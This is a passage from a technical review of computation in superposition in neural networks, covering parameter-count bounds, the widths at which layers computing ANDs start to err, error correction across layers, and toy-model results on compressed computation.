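The count shows that most orders need long descriptions. Fewer than one in 1,000 can have a description more than ten bits shorter than log₂ q!. But the count gives no lower bound for any particular order, and some have very short descriptions.

Suppose the network must replace each active feature with the next one in a fixed circular list of m features. A matrix can do this by splitting the d coordinates into d/2 pairs and rotating each pair by its own angle, chosen at random from the multiples of 360/m degrees. The first feature's direction has equal length in every pair. Applying the matrix to any feature's direction gives the direction of the next feature, and m applications return to the first. The overlaps between directions are typically about 1/√d, as for random directions, and the matrix shifts all active features at once without adding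 any interference.

With a million features and 4,096 dimensions, this takes 2,048 angles of about 20 bits each, or 41,000 bits in total, while a typical rearrangement of a million features takes 18.5 million bits. The number of features in the circular list can grow exponentially with the width, far beyond d²/log d, because a simple rule generates all the outputs.

The number of parameters is better understood as an upper limit on how many features a network can compute when those features share no common rule. Adler and Shavit instead conclude that it is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. But a network may compute far fewer features than this limit, and it may compute far more when the features do share a rule.

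### Pruning and distillation

Adler and Shavit also present their bound as a limit on *pruning*, which removes weights from a trained network, and on *distillation*, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. If a network must remain able to compute any list of q ANDs, no compression method can reduce it below about q log q bits. However, people compressing a trained model usually want to preserve one function, and the bound does not apply to a single function. Shi and colleagues therefore write that applying the bound to pruning or distillation would require showing that the model's task and the way its parameters are counted meet the bound's assumptions.

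The task would have to contain many independent choices that the smaller network's architecture does not already build in. Arbitrary facts are probably the closest real case. No general rule can replace a million unrelated associations that a model has learned, so a smaller model that reproduces them all needs enough bits to specify each one. Grammar or arithmetic may compress much further. How far depends on the shortest description of the function the model has learned, and nobody knows how to compute that description for a large network.

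Adler and Shavit suggest extending the bound to language models by shuffling a text of r words in many ways and training the same architecture on each version. If sufficiently different shuffles always led to functions that disagree on enough inputs, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits of parameters. They don't prove that this condition holds, and it seems doubtful. Shuffled text contains little to learn except the frequency of each word, which is the same in every shuffle, so the trained models would probably be similar unless they memorised the text.

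Storage also has to be measured in bits. If a tenth of a network's weights are kept at 8 bits each, their values take 0.8 bits per original weight, but the choice of which weights to keep can encode another 0.47 bits. Counting only the remaining weights therefore understates what the pruned network can store. Conversely, rounding every weight from 16 bits to 4 removes three quarters of the bits without changing the number of weights.

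The bound applies to a compressed model only if the model passes a test that uses every feature, because the bound is on errors over inputs that each make a different listed AND true. Ordinary evaluations rarely include such a test. If most test inputs use only a small part of what the original model computes, a much smaller model can drop the rest and still score almost as well without contradicting the bound.

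## The width at which a layer starts to make errors

A network with enough parameters for a list of ANDs can still get some of them wrong, because every AND takes its inputs from the same vector, where features interfere with one another. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; also titled *The Ball and the Box*) sets the parameter limit aside by giving every AND its own threshold unit, and calculates how wide the vector must then be. Its results include the constant factors that most of the earlier bounds omit, and these factors depend heavily on what counts as success.

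### Four standards of success

In the model, each of the m features has a random direction with d normally distributed entries of variance 1/d, so its length is close to 1. An input turns on exactly k features, chosen at random independently of the directions, and the activation vector is the sum of their directions. The unit for "x AND y" takes the dot product of the activation vector with the directions of x and y, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Without interference the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 3/2, midway between 1 and 2. There are m(m − 1)/2 such units, one for each pair of features. The width d is the number of entries in the activation vector and does not include these units.

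With so many outputs, "the layer works" can mean several things:

| What has to be right | Exact condition | Width with a threshold of 3/2 | Width with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| a typical AND | the expected share of wrong outputs goes to 0 | d/k grows without limit | the same |
| every AND on a typical input | the probability of any wrong output goes to 0 | 8k log m | 2k log m |
| the total number of errors, on average | the expected number of wrong outputs goes to 0 | 16k log m | 4k log m |
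| every AND on every input | no set of k features produces a wrong output | order k² log m | – |

The logarithms are natural. The four widths with explicit constants are asymptotic and apply as k and m/k grow without bound and log k becomes negligible next to log m. They are sharp in this limit, meaning that any fixed percentage more width is enough and any fixed percentage less is too little.

Which standard to use depends on what happens to the outputs. If a single wrong step would ruin the calculation, every AND must be right on a typical input. If each wrong output does a fixed amount of harm, the expected number of wrong outputs matters. Someone who knows the directions and can choose the inputs can exploit any input that fails, and only the standard in the last row rules out such inputs. Memory theory has a similar distinction: in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*, McEliece,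 Posner and colleagues (1987) found that the number of vectors a Hopfield network can hold differs by a constant factor depending on whether most or all of them must be recoverable.

### Deriving the threshold from extreme readings

The typical interference is σ = √(k/d). An absent feature's reading is then normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and a present feature's reading has mean 1 and the same standard deviation. This is almost exact when the feature directions are normally distributed. Given the length of the activation vector, the absent features' readings are independent, and the corrections for the present features vanish as k grows.

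A standard normal value exceeds t with probability of roughly exp(−t²/2), so among k such values the largest is near √(2 log k). Define

λ₁ = √(2 log k) and λ₀ = √(2 log(m − k))

The readings of present features then range from about 1 − σλ₁ to 1 + σλ₁, and the largest reading of an absent feature is about σλ₀.

The highest sum for a false AND combines the highest present reading with the highest absent one and comes to 1 + σ(λ₁ + λ₀). Two absent features reach only 2σλ₀, which stays below the threshold at the widths that matter. The lowest sum for a true AND combines the two lowest present readings and is about 2 − 2σλ₁. One threshold can separate all the true ANDs from all the false ones only if

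1 + σ(λ₁ + λ₀) < 2 − 2σλ₁

which simplifies to σ(3λ₁ + λ₀) < 1. Since σ² = k/d, this means

d > k(3λ₁ + λ₀)²

To first order, the best threshold lies halfway between the two extremes, at 3/2 + σ(λ₀ − λ₁)/2. It is above 3/2 because one of the readings in a false AND can come from the much larger pool of absent features. If the threshold is fixed at 3/2, false ANDs have a margin of only 1/2, so the condition becomes σ(λ₁ + λ₀) < 1/2, or d > 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)².

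If λ₁ is negligible, these two widths are kλ₀² = 2k log m and 4kλ₀² = 8k log m, as in the table. The best threshold is then close to 2, which doubles the margin for false ANDs compared with a threshold of 3/2 and reduces the width by a factor of four. At a fixed width, the same factor applies to log m, so a layer that can handle m features with the best threshold can handle only about the fourth root of m with a threshold of 3/2.

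Li and colleagues prove that when all the units share the same weights and threshold, no choice of these values makes the units reliable below a width of k(3λ₁ + λ₀)², even if the values are chosen after seeing the readings. It is an open question whether units with individually adjusted weights could be reliable at a smaller width.

Other functions need different widths. To compute an OR, a layer has to distinguish two absent features with high readings, which sum to 2σλ₀, from a present feature and an absent one with low readings, which sum to 1 − σ(λ₁ + λ₀). This requires d > k(λ₁ + 3λ₀)². The bound tends to 18k log m, nine times the width needed for an AND.

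A layer can also threshold every feature separately and then compute the ANDs from the clean values. The highest reading of an absent feature then only has to stay below the lowest reading of a present one, so a width of k(λ₁ + λ₀)² is enough. If m = k⁴, that is 36% of the width needed to compute the ANDs directly, because the noise of two features no longer adds up before the threshold. But this method needs m units to hold the clean values, one for each feature.

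### Errors in bursts

Suppose three features are present, with readings of 1.25, 1.00 and 0.85, and the three highest readings among the absent features are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26. These are the sums for the nine false ANDs that combine them:

| Present feature | with 0.30 | with 0.28 | with 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.11 |

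With a threshold of 3/2, one high reading makes three outputs wrong. If that reading had been 1.15 instead of 1.25, all nine outputs would be right. Raising the threshold to 1.7 also makes all nine right, and the true ANDs still pass because their lowest sum is 1.85.

In a large dictionary, an unusually high reading of one present feature can combine with thousands or millions of absent features and cause errors. Most inputs have no such reading and produce no errors, but a few produce a great many. Keeping the expected number of errors small therefore takes more width than making it unlikely that an input produces any.

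The expected number adds up the error probabilities of the individual ANDs, so it would be the same if their errors were independent. About km false ANDs have one member present, and the noise in each sum has a standard deviation of √2σ. Among km independent values of this size, the largest would be about

√2σ × √(2 log(km)) = σ√(2(λ₁² + λ₀²))

If the km pairs of readings were independent, keeping their largest sum below 1/2 would require d > 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²). The actual maximum is σ(λ₁ + λ₀), which is smaller than the maximum for independent pairs whenever λ₀ exceeds λ₁. Independent pairs would include sums in which both readings are equally extreme, but k present features seldom include one with a reading that extreme.

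The paper's title refers to the same difference. If one plots the two noise values of each AND against each other, the pairs fill a rectangle, because each combines one of k values with one of m − k values. By contrast, km independent pairs would fill a disc. When an AND has more inputs, the rectangle becomes a box and the disc becomes a ball.

The gap between the two standards therefore depends on how much the ANDs share features. If no two ANDs on a list have a feature in common, both standards require the same width. Li and colleagues also consider lists in which each present feature has a separate set of absent partners. Sharing lowers the width needed for reliability only when these sets have more than k members. So errors would be more independent in a network that computes a short list of ANDs, with few partners for each feature, than in one that computes every pair.

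The full formulas matter because the limits are far from the values at any realistic size:

| Standard | Threshold | Width | Limit, in units of k log m | At m = k⁴, in the same units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every AND right on a typical input | 3/2 | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 8 | 18 |
| every AND right on a typical input | best | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2 | 12.5 |
| expected number of errors near 0 | 3/2 | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 16 | 20 |
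| expected number of errors near 0 | best | 2k(√2λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 4 | 13.3 |

The limit of 2k log m is accurate to within 10% only when m reaches about k to the power 3,800. At m = k⁴, the best threshold saves about a third of the width, rather than the three quarters the limit implies. At this size, the choice between the two standards changes the width by only about 10%, although it still greatly affects what one observes.

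### Simulations with a trillion features

Li and colleagues simulated a layer with k = 1,024 and m = k⁴, or about 1.1 trillion features and 6 × 10²³ ANDs. There are too many feature directions to store, so the simulation draws the readings directly from their exact distribution. It needs only the readings of the 1,024 present features and the few most extreme readings of absent ones. All the ANDs are right if the highest sum for a false AND is below the threshold and the lowest sum for a true AND is above it.

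At this size √(2 log k) overestimates the largest of k normal values. The simulations instead use the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/k, which is 3.10 instead of 3.72, and treat the absent features in the same way. This puts the predicted transition at 273,387 dimensions instead of about 355,000. Each row below summarises 4,096 random draws of directions and input, with the threshold halfway between the predicted extremes:

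| Width relative to the predicted transition | Draws with every AND right | Expected number of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 2,500,000 |
| 1 | 15.5% | 427 |
| 1.2 | 82.5% | 6.7 |
| 1.35 | 97.3% | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 0.018 |

At the predicted transition, the layer produces at least one wrong output in 85% of draws, so it fails on most inputs. Its average accuracy is still almost perfect, because the expected fraction of wrong outputs is 427 divided by 6 × 10²³, or about 7 × 10⁻²².

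For comparison, a layer that always outputs 0 would be wrong on every input with 1,024 features present, because 523,776 ANDs are then true, but only a fraction 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ of its outputs would be wrong. At 0.6 times the transition width, the simulated layer makes nearly five times as many errors as this all-zero layer.

Average accuracy is so high because both members are absent in all but about two in a billion of the ANDs. The sums for these ANDs are close to 0, far from the threshold, so the layer still computes them correctly at widths where the harder cases fail. This is also why the width needed for a typical AND does not depend on m. We can't tell from average accuracy whether the layer fails rarely or on nearly every input.

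Counting errors in a sample can also mislead. At 1.35 times the transition width, Li and colleagues estimated the mean number of errors from 4,096 draws as 0.063, with a standard error of 0.011, while the exact calculation gives 0.327. Most of the mean comes from bursts of errors too rare to appear in that many draws, and the standard error doesn't reflect them because it is calculated from the same draws.

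A more extreme case has k = 1,024, m = k⁶⁴, a threshold of 3/2, and a width 1.5 times the transition width for that threshold. All 4,096 draws were free of errors, but the expected number of errors is about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Nearly all of that number comes from draws in which a present feature's reading is about 20 standard deviations too high, which would happen roughly once in 10⁸⁶ draws. Such a layer is reliable for practical purposes, so the expected number of errors is misleading here.

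The choice of threshold also matters at ordinary sizes. With m = k⁴ and 369,072 dimensions, the halfway threshold gets every AND right on 3,984 of the 4,096 draws, while a threshold of 3/2 does so on only 2.

The transition is gradual at these sizes. According to a finer approximation in the paper, a 99% success rate at m = k⁴ requires a layer 1.54 times as wide as the transition width for k = 1,024 and 2.20 times as wide for k = 64. Even with a million features present, the layer would need to be 1.22 times as wide. In the simulations at widths above the transition, the layer succeeded at least as often as the approximation predicted.

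Each draw also picks new directions, but a trained network has one fixed set. A 99% success rate over draws still implies that at least 90% of direction sets work on at least 90% of inputs, since otherwise more than 1% of draws would fail.

### Other activity in the same vector

A residual stream usually carries much that a particular layer does not read, such as the results of earlier layers or information about a token's position. To model this, Li and colleagues add an independent random vector to the activation vector. If the added vector's squared length, or energy, averages s, the condition for reliability becomes

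d > (k + s)(3λ₁ + λ₀)²

The required width grows in proportion to the total energy of the vector. Suppose 4,096 features are present and the ANDs involve only 1,024 of them. The other 3,072 contribute an energy of about 3,072, so the layer needs four times the width it would need without them.

The added content increases the noise in every reading, because σ becomes √((k + s)/d). It does not change λ₁ or λ₀, which depend only on how many of the features being read are present and absent. A feature that the layer doesn't read therefore requires extra width only while it is present. The best threshold also depends on σ, so a threshold calculated from the 1,024 features alone would be too close to 3/2.

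This result assumes that the extra content is independent of the features being read and has no preferred direction. Content that overlaps systematically with some of the features could do more or less damage than expected from its energy.

### What depends on random directions and inputs

Some of these results also hold for other random codes. If the entries are independent draws from any well-behaved distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, such as entries of ±1/√d, then with a threshold of 3/2, a width slightly above 16k log(km) makes the expected number of errors go to zero. The derivation of the reliability threshold uses the exact joint distribution of the readings, which is known only for normally distributed entries.

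Recognising single features doesn't require random directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with on the order of d/log m features active, thresholds can read every feature correctly with high probability if all overlaps are small and the directions cover the space almost evenly. The result also requires each feature to be on or off at random, independently of the others.

A layer needs a width of order k² log m to compute every AND correctly on every input because, as with single features, someone who knows the directions can choose features whose overlaps with one unit's weights all have the same sign. So a layer of width 8k log m, which is enough for typical inputs, almost certainly fails on some input once k is large.

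The factor log m comes from using a random linear code, since a code designed for the task can avoid it. Li and colleagues number the features from 1 to m and represent a set of k of them by a polynomial that is zero at the numbers of the active features and at least 1 at all the others. Its 2k coefficients are the activations. The polynomial's value at any number is a weighted sum of these coefficients plus a constant, so a unit can compute the AND of two features by adding the values at their numbers and outputting 1 if the total is below 1/2. This gives every AND exactly in 2k dimensions, whatever m is. However, the coefficients become very large and the margins tiny in comparison, so even slight noise would cause errors.

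Trained networks depart from the model mainly because real features occur together. Prieto and colleagues offer one reason why training can then favour aligned directions. Many networks train with *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This sum is about m if each of m features has its own direction of length 1, but only d if the network represents just the d strongest patterns of co-occurrence. In the second case, features that share a pattern have overlapping directions. In Prieto and colleagues' word model, related words clustered strongly at 200 dimensions and less at 800, but adding weight decay restored the clustering.

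In such a code, the readings of present and absent features depend on which features occur together, so the formulas for λ₁ and λ₀ do not apply. The reliability threshold for learned directions is still an open problem.

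## Errors across many layers and how they are corrected

Most of the widths calculated so far are for a layer that receives a clean sum of feature directions. In a deep network, only the first layer receives such an input. Every later layer receives the previous layer's output, including its errors, and adds errors of its own. Errors that are harmless after one layer can therefore accumulate and make the result wrong after twenty.

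### A bundle that forgets its first item

Memory theory has a simple case of this problem. Suppose a memory of ±1s takes in vectors one at a time. After adding each new vector, it keeps only the sign of every entry, choosing at random where the sum is zero. Clarkson and colleagues prove that once r vectors are in the bundle, each entry agrees with the first vector with probability

1/2 + 1/2ʳ

Half the time, the new vector's entry matches the current one, which then survives. Otherwise the two cancel, and the random choice destroys whatever the entry recorded. Each new vector therefore halves the amount by which agreement with an earlier vector exceeds the 50% expected by chance. After ten vectors and nine roundings, agreement with the first vector is 50.1%. Rounding only once, after adding all ten, leaves it at 62%.

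Suppose ten unrelated vectors of ±1s, each with 10,000 dimensions, are added together into a bundle. The dot product of any two of them, divided by 10,000, is typically about 0.01 in size. If the bundle is rounded to ±1s once, after all ten are added, its dot product with the first vector is about 0.25 on the same scale, which is easy to detect. If it is rounded after each of the nine additions, that falls to about 0.002, which is too small to tell apart from the dot product with an unrelated vector. With this repeated rounding, each further vector halves the dot product again, so detecting the first vector requires four times as many dimensions.

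The repeated rounding does so much damage because half of all entries are rounded at random. Two ±1s add up to −2, 0 or 2, and 0 is exactly halfway between the permitted values. Rounding can remove noise only if the correct values are well away from that midpoint.

### A chain of ANDs

On/off features have a margin for error because their readings should be near 0 or 1. Suppose every layer computes ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1), the AND of two readings from the layer before. Suppose also that all the features are present, so every reading should be 1, but interference lowers each one by 0.01. If two readings both equal r, their AND is 2r − 1, which the next layer reads as 2r − 1.01.

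For comparison, suppose a second network follows each AND layer with a layer that replaces readings above 2/3 by 1 and readings below 1/3 by 0:

| ANDs computed | Reading without correction | Reading with correction, before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.01 | 0.97 |

Without correction, the sixth AND outputs 0 even though all its inputs are present. The error roughly doubles at each layer because the AND adds the errors of its two inputs. If the errors are independent and have random signs, the typical error grows by a factor of only √2 per layer and passes 0.3 after nine ANDs instead of four. With correction, the error before rounding stays at 0.03 however long the chain is, but the network needs twice as many layers.

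### Correction layers

Hänni and colleagues describe a layer that corrects all m features at once, although it has far fewer than m neurons. It uses the function

3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

which is 0 up to 1/3, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from 2/3 on. A reading of 0.2 becomes 0 and a reading of 0.9 becomes 1. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, so there has to be some ambiguous interval between 0 and 1, and small differences grow there: 0.45 becomes 0.35, and 0.55 becomes 0.65. Larger weights can make the interval narrower but can't remove it. Exact rounding therefore requires every value to arrive within some fixed margin of the correct one, here 1/3.

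The layer first writes the features in a new code in which each neuron's correct value is a whole number, because it can't round m readings separately. Every feature gets a random set of about √(d/k) neurons and a random sign for each of them. Each neuron adds up the readings of its features, multiplied by these signs. The sum should be 1 or −1 if one of those features is present, and 0 if none is. For example, readings of 0.96, 0.05, −0.08 and 0.10 with signs +, −, + and + add up to 0.93, which rounds to 1. Two present features sometimes share a neuron, so the full rounding function is a staircase with a step for each whole number from −2 to 2, which takes eight ReLUs per neuron of the new code.

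Each neuron of the new code adds up about m/√(kd) readings. If a reading is typically off by √(k/d), the sum is typically off by

√(m/√(kd)) × √(k/d) = √(m√k/d^1.5)

This is small if m is well below d^1.5/√k. After the sums are rounded, the main remaining error comes from overlaps between the present features in the new code, and it is again about √(k/d), apart from a logarithmic factor.

The layer can remove less error as the number of features, m, grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it tolerates input errors of up to d^(1/4)/(√m k^(1/4)), where d is the number of neurons and k is the number of active features. With few active features and m close to d, a layer of 10,000 neurons could reduce errors from about 0.1 to about 0.01. As m approaches d^1.5, the largest error the layer tolerates shrinks to within logarithmic factors of the error it leaves behind.

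Hänni and colleagues conclude that a network of width d that alternates AND layers with correction layers can emulate a logic circuit with about d^1.5 gates in each layer. Their theorem covers inputs for which at most k values are on at every stage of the circuit, and the network may fail on a negligible fraction of these inputs. For a circuit with m gates per layer, the required width is of order m^(2/3)k², ignoring logarithmic factors. The circuit's depth can be any fixed power of m, and the network has twice as many layers as the circuit.

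Hänni and colleagues sketch a proof of this theorem. The sketch relies on their doubtful √m width for ANDs of superposed inputs, but a circuit with m gates per layer needs only about m chosen ANDs at a time, and the exponent 2/3 holds for those. The sketch also doesn't track the errors through both kinds of layer to check that the correction always removes more error than the AND layer adds.

The exponent is a poor guide at realistic widths. The proof requires every neuron to round correctly. If that takes a margin of four standard deviations, the typical error of a sum can be at most 1/12, which limits m to d^1.5/(144√k). This limit exceeds d only if d is above about 20,700k, or about a million neurons for 50 active features. The true requirement is probably milder, because each reading averages over many neurons, so a few wrong ones have little effect.

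### Handing over readings or decisions

Adler and Shavit's network computes a chosen list of ANDs with nearly as few parameters as possible, and it handles close to d² features instead of d^1.5. It rounds after each stage, so its output is exactly the code for the correct answers and the next stage starts without error. Later stages therefore work as well as the first, provided that the intermediate results stay sparse enough. The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues instead resets the error in the readings to a small value above zero.

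Borobia and colleagues attribute the two capacities to different requirements on what one layer passes to the next. If the layer passes on approximate linear readings, each must be close to its true value of 0 or 1, but if the readings are thresholded first, the total interference from the features present only has to stay within the margin.

A simplified calculation shows how this changes the exponent. Let each feature use c neurons. If two features share one neuron, each shifts the other's reading by 1/c. Keeping all such shifts down to about 1/√d therefore takes about √d neurons per feature, while a threshold can tolerate much larger shifts and needs only about log m neurons per feature. Each neuron adds up the readings of mc/d features, so its typical error is

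√(mc/d) × √(k/d) = √(mck)/d

Setting c = √(d/k) gives the earlier limit of about d^1.5/√k features, while setting c = log m raises the limit to about d²/(k log m). For a fixed number of active features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a layer of 10,000 neurons could then handle 100 million features instead of one million.

In both codes, when one feature is present, the squared reading of an absent feature averages about 1/d, close to the lowest possible value. The code with many neurons per feature spreads this interference across most readings as small errors. In the code with few neurons per feature, most readings are exactly right and a few have large errors, which a threshold can still remove.

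We therefore cannot infer that thresholds will work from the average interference being close to the floor. Borobia and colleagues give an extreme example in which several features share each of d orthogonal directions. The average squared interference is exactly at the floor, but no readout can distinguish two features that share a direction.

They also calculate, for a given code, the activity at which thresholds stop being reliable. At this activity, some combination of features makes at least one feature impossible to detect by thresholding any weighted sum. These are the averages for small codes with twice as many features as dimensions:

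| Width | Random code | Code trained on the fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| 400 | 8.9 | 10.5 |

The values for random codes grow roughly as √d, as expected if handling every input requires a width of order k². Training helps, but its advantage falls from 42% at a width of 50 to 18% at 400. Networks trained on the squared error, the more usual choice, had values close to 1 at every width, so two active features could make some feature unreadable. The 40 released matrices of learned directions also did worse than random codes of the same shape, reaching guaranteed failure with 4 to 40 fewer features present. All these limits concern the worst input for the worst feature, so thresholds may still work on most inputs when more features are active.

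### Many small networks inside a large one

The same problem arises when a large network contains many small multi-layer networks, only a few of which run on any given input. In the first published design of this kind, the large network has several copies of each neuron in the small networks and reads the neuron's value by averaging the copies. If at most *a* of the *n* small networks run at once, the large network needs roughly *a* times as many parameters as all *n* combined, ignoring logarithmic factors.

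The error estimate in that design was right for one layer but wrong for several, because the noise grew too quickly from layer to layer. A small network that is not running has activations of zero, but its weights are still part of the large network's matrices. The running networks leak a little noise into it through shared neurons. In the next layer, its weights process this noise and pass it on, some of it to the running networks.

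If each small network has w neurons per layer, the first leak is typically about √(aw/d). All n small networks return noise, so each further layer multiplies the error by about √(nw/d). This factor exceeds 1 whenever the small networks together have more neurons than the large one, which is the only time they need to share neurons.

A corrected design blocks most of this noise with the flat part of the ReLU. It requires each small network to output exactly zero when it is not running, even if its input contains a little noise. A slightly negative offset can provide this tolerance. Large neurons that serve only idle networks then stay at zero, so noise can pass only through neurons that a running network is using. From the second layer on, the typical error in a running network at layer l is about

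w√((l − 1)an)/d

Suppose a layer of 10,000 neurons holds 10,000 small networks with four neurons per layer each, and two of them run at a time. The first leak is about 0.028, and the multiplier √(nw/d) is 2. Ignoring constants, the errors are:

| Layer | Every neuron passes noise on | Idle neurons stay at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 15,000 | 0.25 |

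The corrected design also limits which copies can share a large neuron. Copies of different neurons in the same small network never share one, because those neurons are often active together. Two neurons from different small networks share at most one large neuron. With c copies of each small neuron, one running network can shift another network's reading by a fraction of at most about 1/c. If the number of other running networks is a, their combined shift is at most about a/c. In the example, counting pairs of large neurons shows that c is at most 25, so the worst direct leak is at least 2/25, or 0.08.

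The assignment of copies changes from layer to layer. If it stayed the same, the idle networks that received the most noise from a running network would also share neurons with it in the next layer, and they would return more noise than the formula predicts.

Errors in the running networks still accumulate, but only as the square root of the depth. For a fixed error, the number of small networks that fit is therefore inversely proportional to the number of layers, unless the small networks also round their own active values. At a fixed depth, the formula for the typical error allows about *d*²/(*aw*²) small networks. Requiring every running network to be right for every possible combination of *a* networks multiplies the squared error by about *a* log *n*, which gives the stricter count of *d*²/(*a*²*w*²).

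The returning noise first appears in the second layer, so suppressing it would not lower the loss of a toy model with only one computing layer. The best design for one layer may therefore be a poor choice for a deep network. For example, a dense random layer can compute ANDs more accurately than the sparse design, but each of its neurons can pass on noise from every feature. The dense layer would need a separate correction layer after it, or some other way to remove the noise.

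These calculations also assume that each layer's output replaces its input. A transformer instead adds the output to the residual stream, so noise already in the stream stays there unless a later layer writes its negative. Rounding a feature inside an MLP layer gives that layer a clean value, but doesn't by itself remove the noise from the stream that later layers read.

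## What trained networks have been found to do

Most of the shared-neuron designs described so far have weights chosen by hand or drawn at random. Training may never reach such weights, or it may find a different way to compute the same functions. Small networks with synthetic tasks give the clearest evidence, because researchers know which functions the network should compute. But the best-known example, a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 functions, turned out to have learned something else. A later version shared its neurons only after researchers changed how training measures error. Nobody has a list of the functions that a language model computes, so the evidence from language models is indirect and disputed.

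### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The test network has 100 input features, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix assigns each feature a direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. One MLP layer with 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its output back, and the transpose of the same matrix then maps the stream to 100 outputs. For each feature x, the network should output x + ReLU(x). The stream already carries x, so the MLP has to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

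The obvious solution assigns one feature to each of the 50 neurons and ignores the other 50 features. ReLU(x)² averages 1/6 when x is uniform between −1 and 1, so an ignored feature adds an average squared error of 1/6 when it is on. The average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and responded to every feature.

Braun and colleagues' method split the weights into components that each handled one feature, and switching off components unrelated to the input barely changed the output. That looks like 100 separate computations on 50 neurons. However, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) applied a newer method to the same kind of network in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and found that the output weights formed a single component, where the older method had found one for each feature. Braun and colleagues also suspected that the solution depended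 less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called it *compressed computation* instead.

### A hidden term in the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√1000, or about 0.03, so each output receives its own feature plus a little of every other active one. Training rewards the neurons for cancelling these additions. Their real target is therefore

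ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is now the list of all 100 feature values, and M is a table with zeros on the diagonal and the overlaps, with their signs reversed, everywhere else.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain layer of 50 neurons directly on this target and reproduced the original results. With M set to zero, no network beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term lost its advantage immediately when they trained it further on clean targets, so the term does more than help training find a good solution. The advantage grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03, their typical size in the original design.

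It may seem odd that a more complicated target gives a lower error. A case with two features and one neuron shows how this can happen. Exactly one feature is on, at 1 or −1, and M adds 0.2 times each feature to the other's target:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Target without mixing | Target with mixing | Output of a shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.2) | (0, 0) |
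| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.2, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Without mixing, the lowest possible squared error is 0.25 per input, whether the neuron handles one feature perfectly or both at half strength. With mixing, the shared neuron reduces the error to 0.18 because the correct outputs for the two features are more alike. But the neuron gives the same output whichever feature is on, so it lowers the loss by computing one function that is roughly right for both.

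The rank argument that gave the lower bound on interference also explains why clean targets offer no such reward. Setting one feature at a time to 1, with the rest off, gives 100 columns of 100 outputs each. The table they form is the product of the output weights, a 100-by-50 matrix, and the neurons' activations, a 50-by-100 matrix, so its rank is at most 50. The correct table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and any table of rank at most 50 differs from it by a total squared error of at least 50. The obvious solution has an error of exactly 50, so sharing neurons can at best match it on inputs with one feature on.

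This limit doesn't apply to the absolute-value network that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. The compressed-computation network ends with a weighted sum, but the absolute-value network then applies a ReLU, which removes negative interference from its outputs.

Shi and colleagues note that Bhagat and colleagues' curves come from single training runs. The learned solution is also not fully understood. The trained network's neurons read and write mostly within 50 directions determined by M, but weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M did not achieve an error as low as the trained network's. These limitations do little to weaken the main finding, since the advantage disappears when M is removed.

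### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing term, so the 50 neurons had to produce the 100 ReLUs alone. Each of the 100 features was on with probability 2%, so on average two were on at a time. When they trained this network on squared error, it computed the ReLU for only half the features. When they trained it on the average fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well.

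The standard deviation of the features' errors, divided by their mean, measures how evenly the error is spread across features. This ratio was 0.999 under squared error, as expected if half the errors are near zero and the other half are large. It was between 0.028 and 0.046 under exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

We can estimate why the exponent matters so much. According to Shi and colleagues, the network trained on the fourth power responds to a feature at about 81% of the correct strength. If it does so for all 100 features, the diagonal of the output table sums to 81, and the rank limit forces the squared entries to sum to at least 81²/50, or 131. The diagonal accounts for 66 of this. The remaining 65 or so must be interference, which comes to about 0.08 on each of the 99 other outputs when one feature is on. These are the total errors for one active feature at 1:

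| Solution | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Half the features served perfectly, half ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All served at 81%, with interference spread evenly | 0.69 | 0.006 |

Squared error is lower for the first solution because the squares of 99 small errors add up to more than the square of one large error that occurs half the time. With a fourth-power loss, the small errors contribute very little. The trained network's measured loss was 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. This gain is smaller than the idealised estimate, presumably because the interference is uneven and several features are often active at once.

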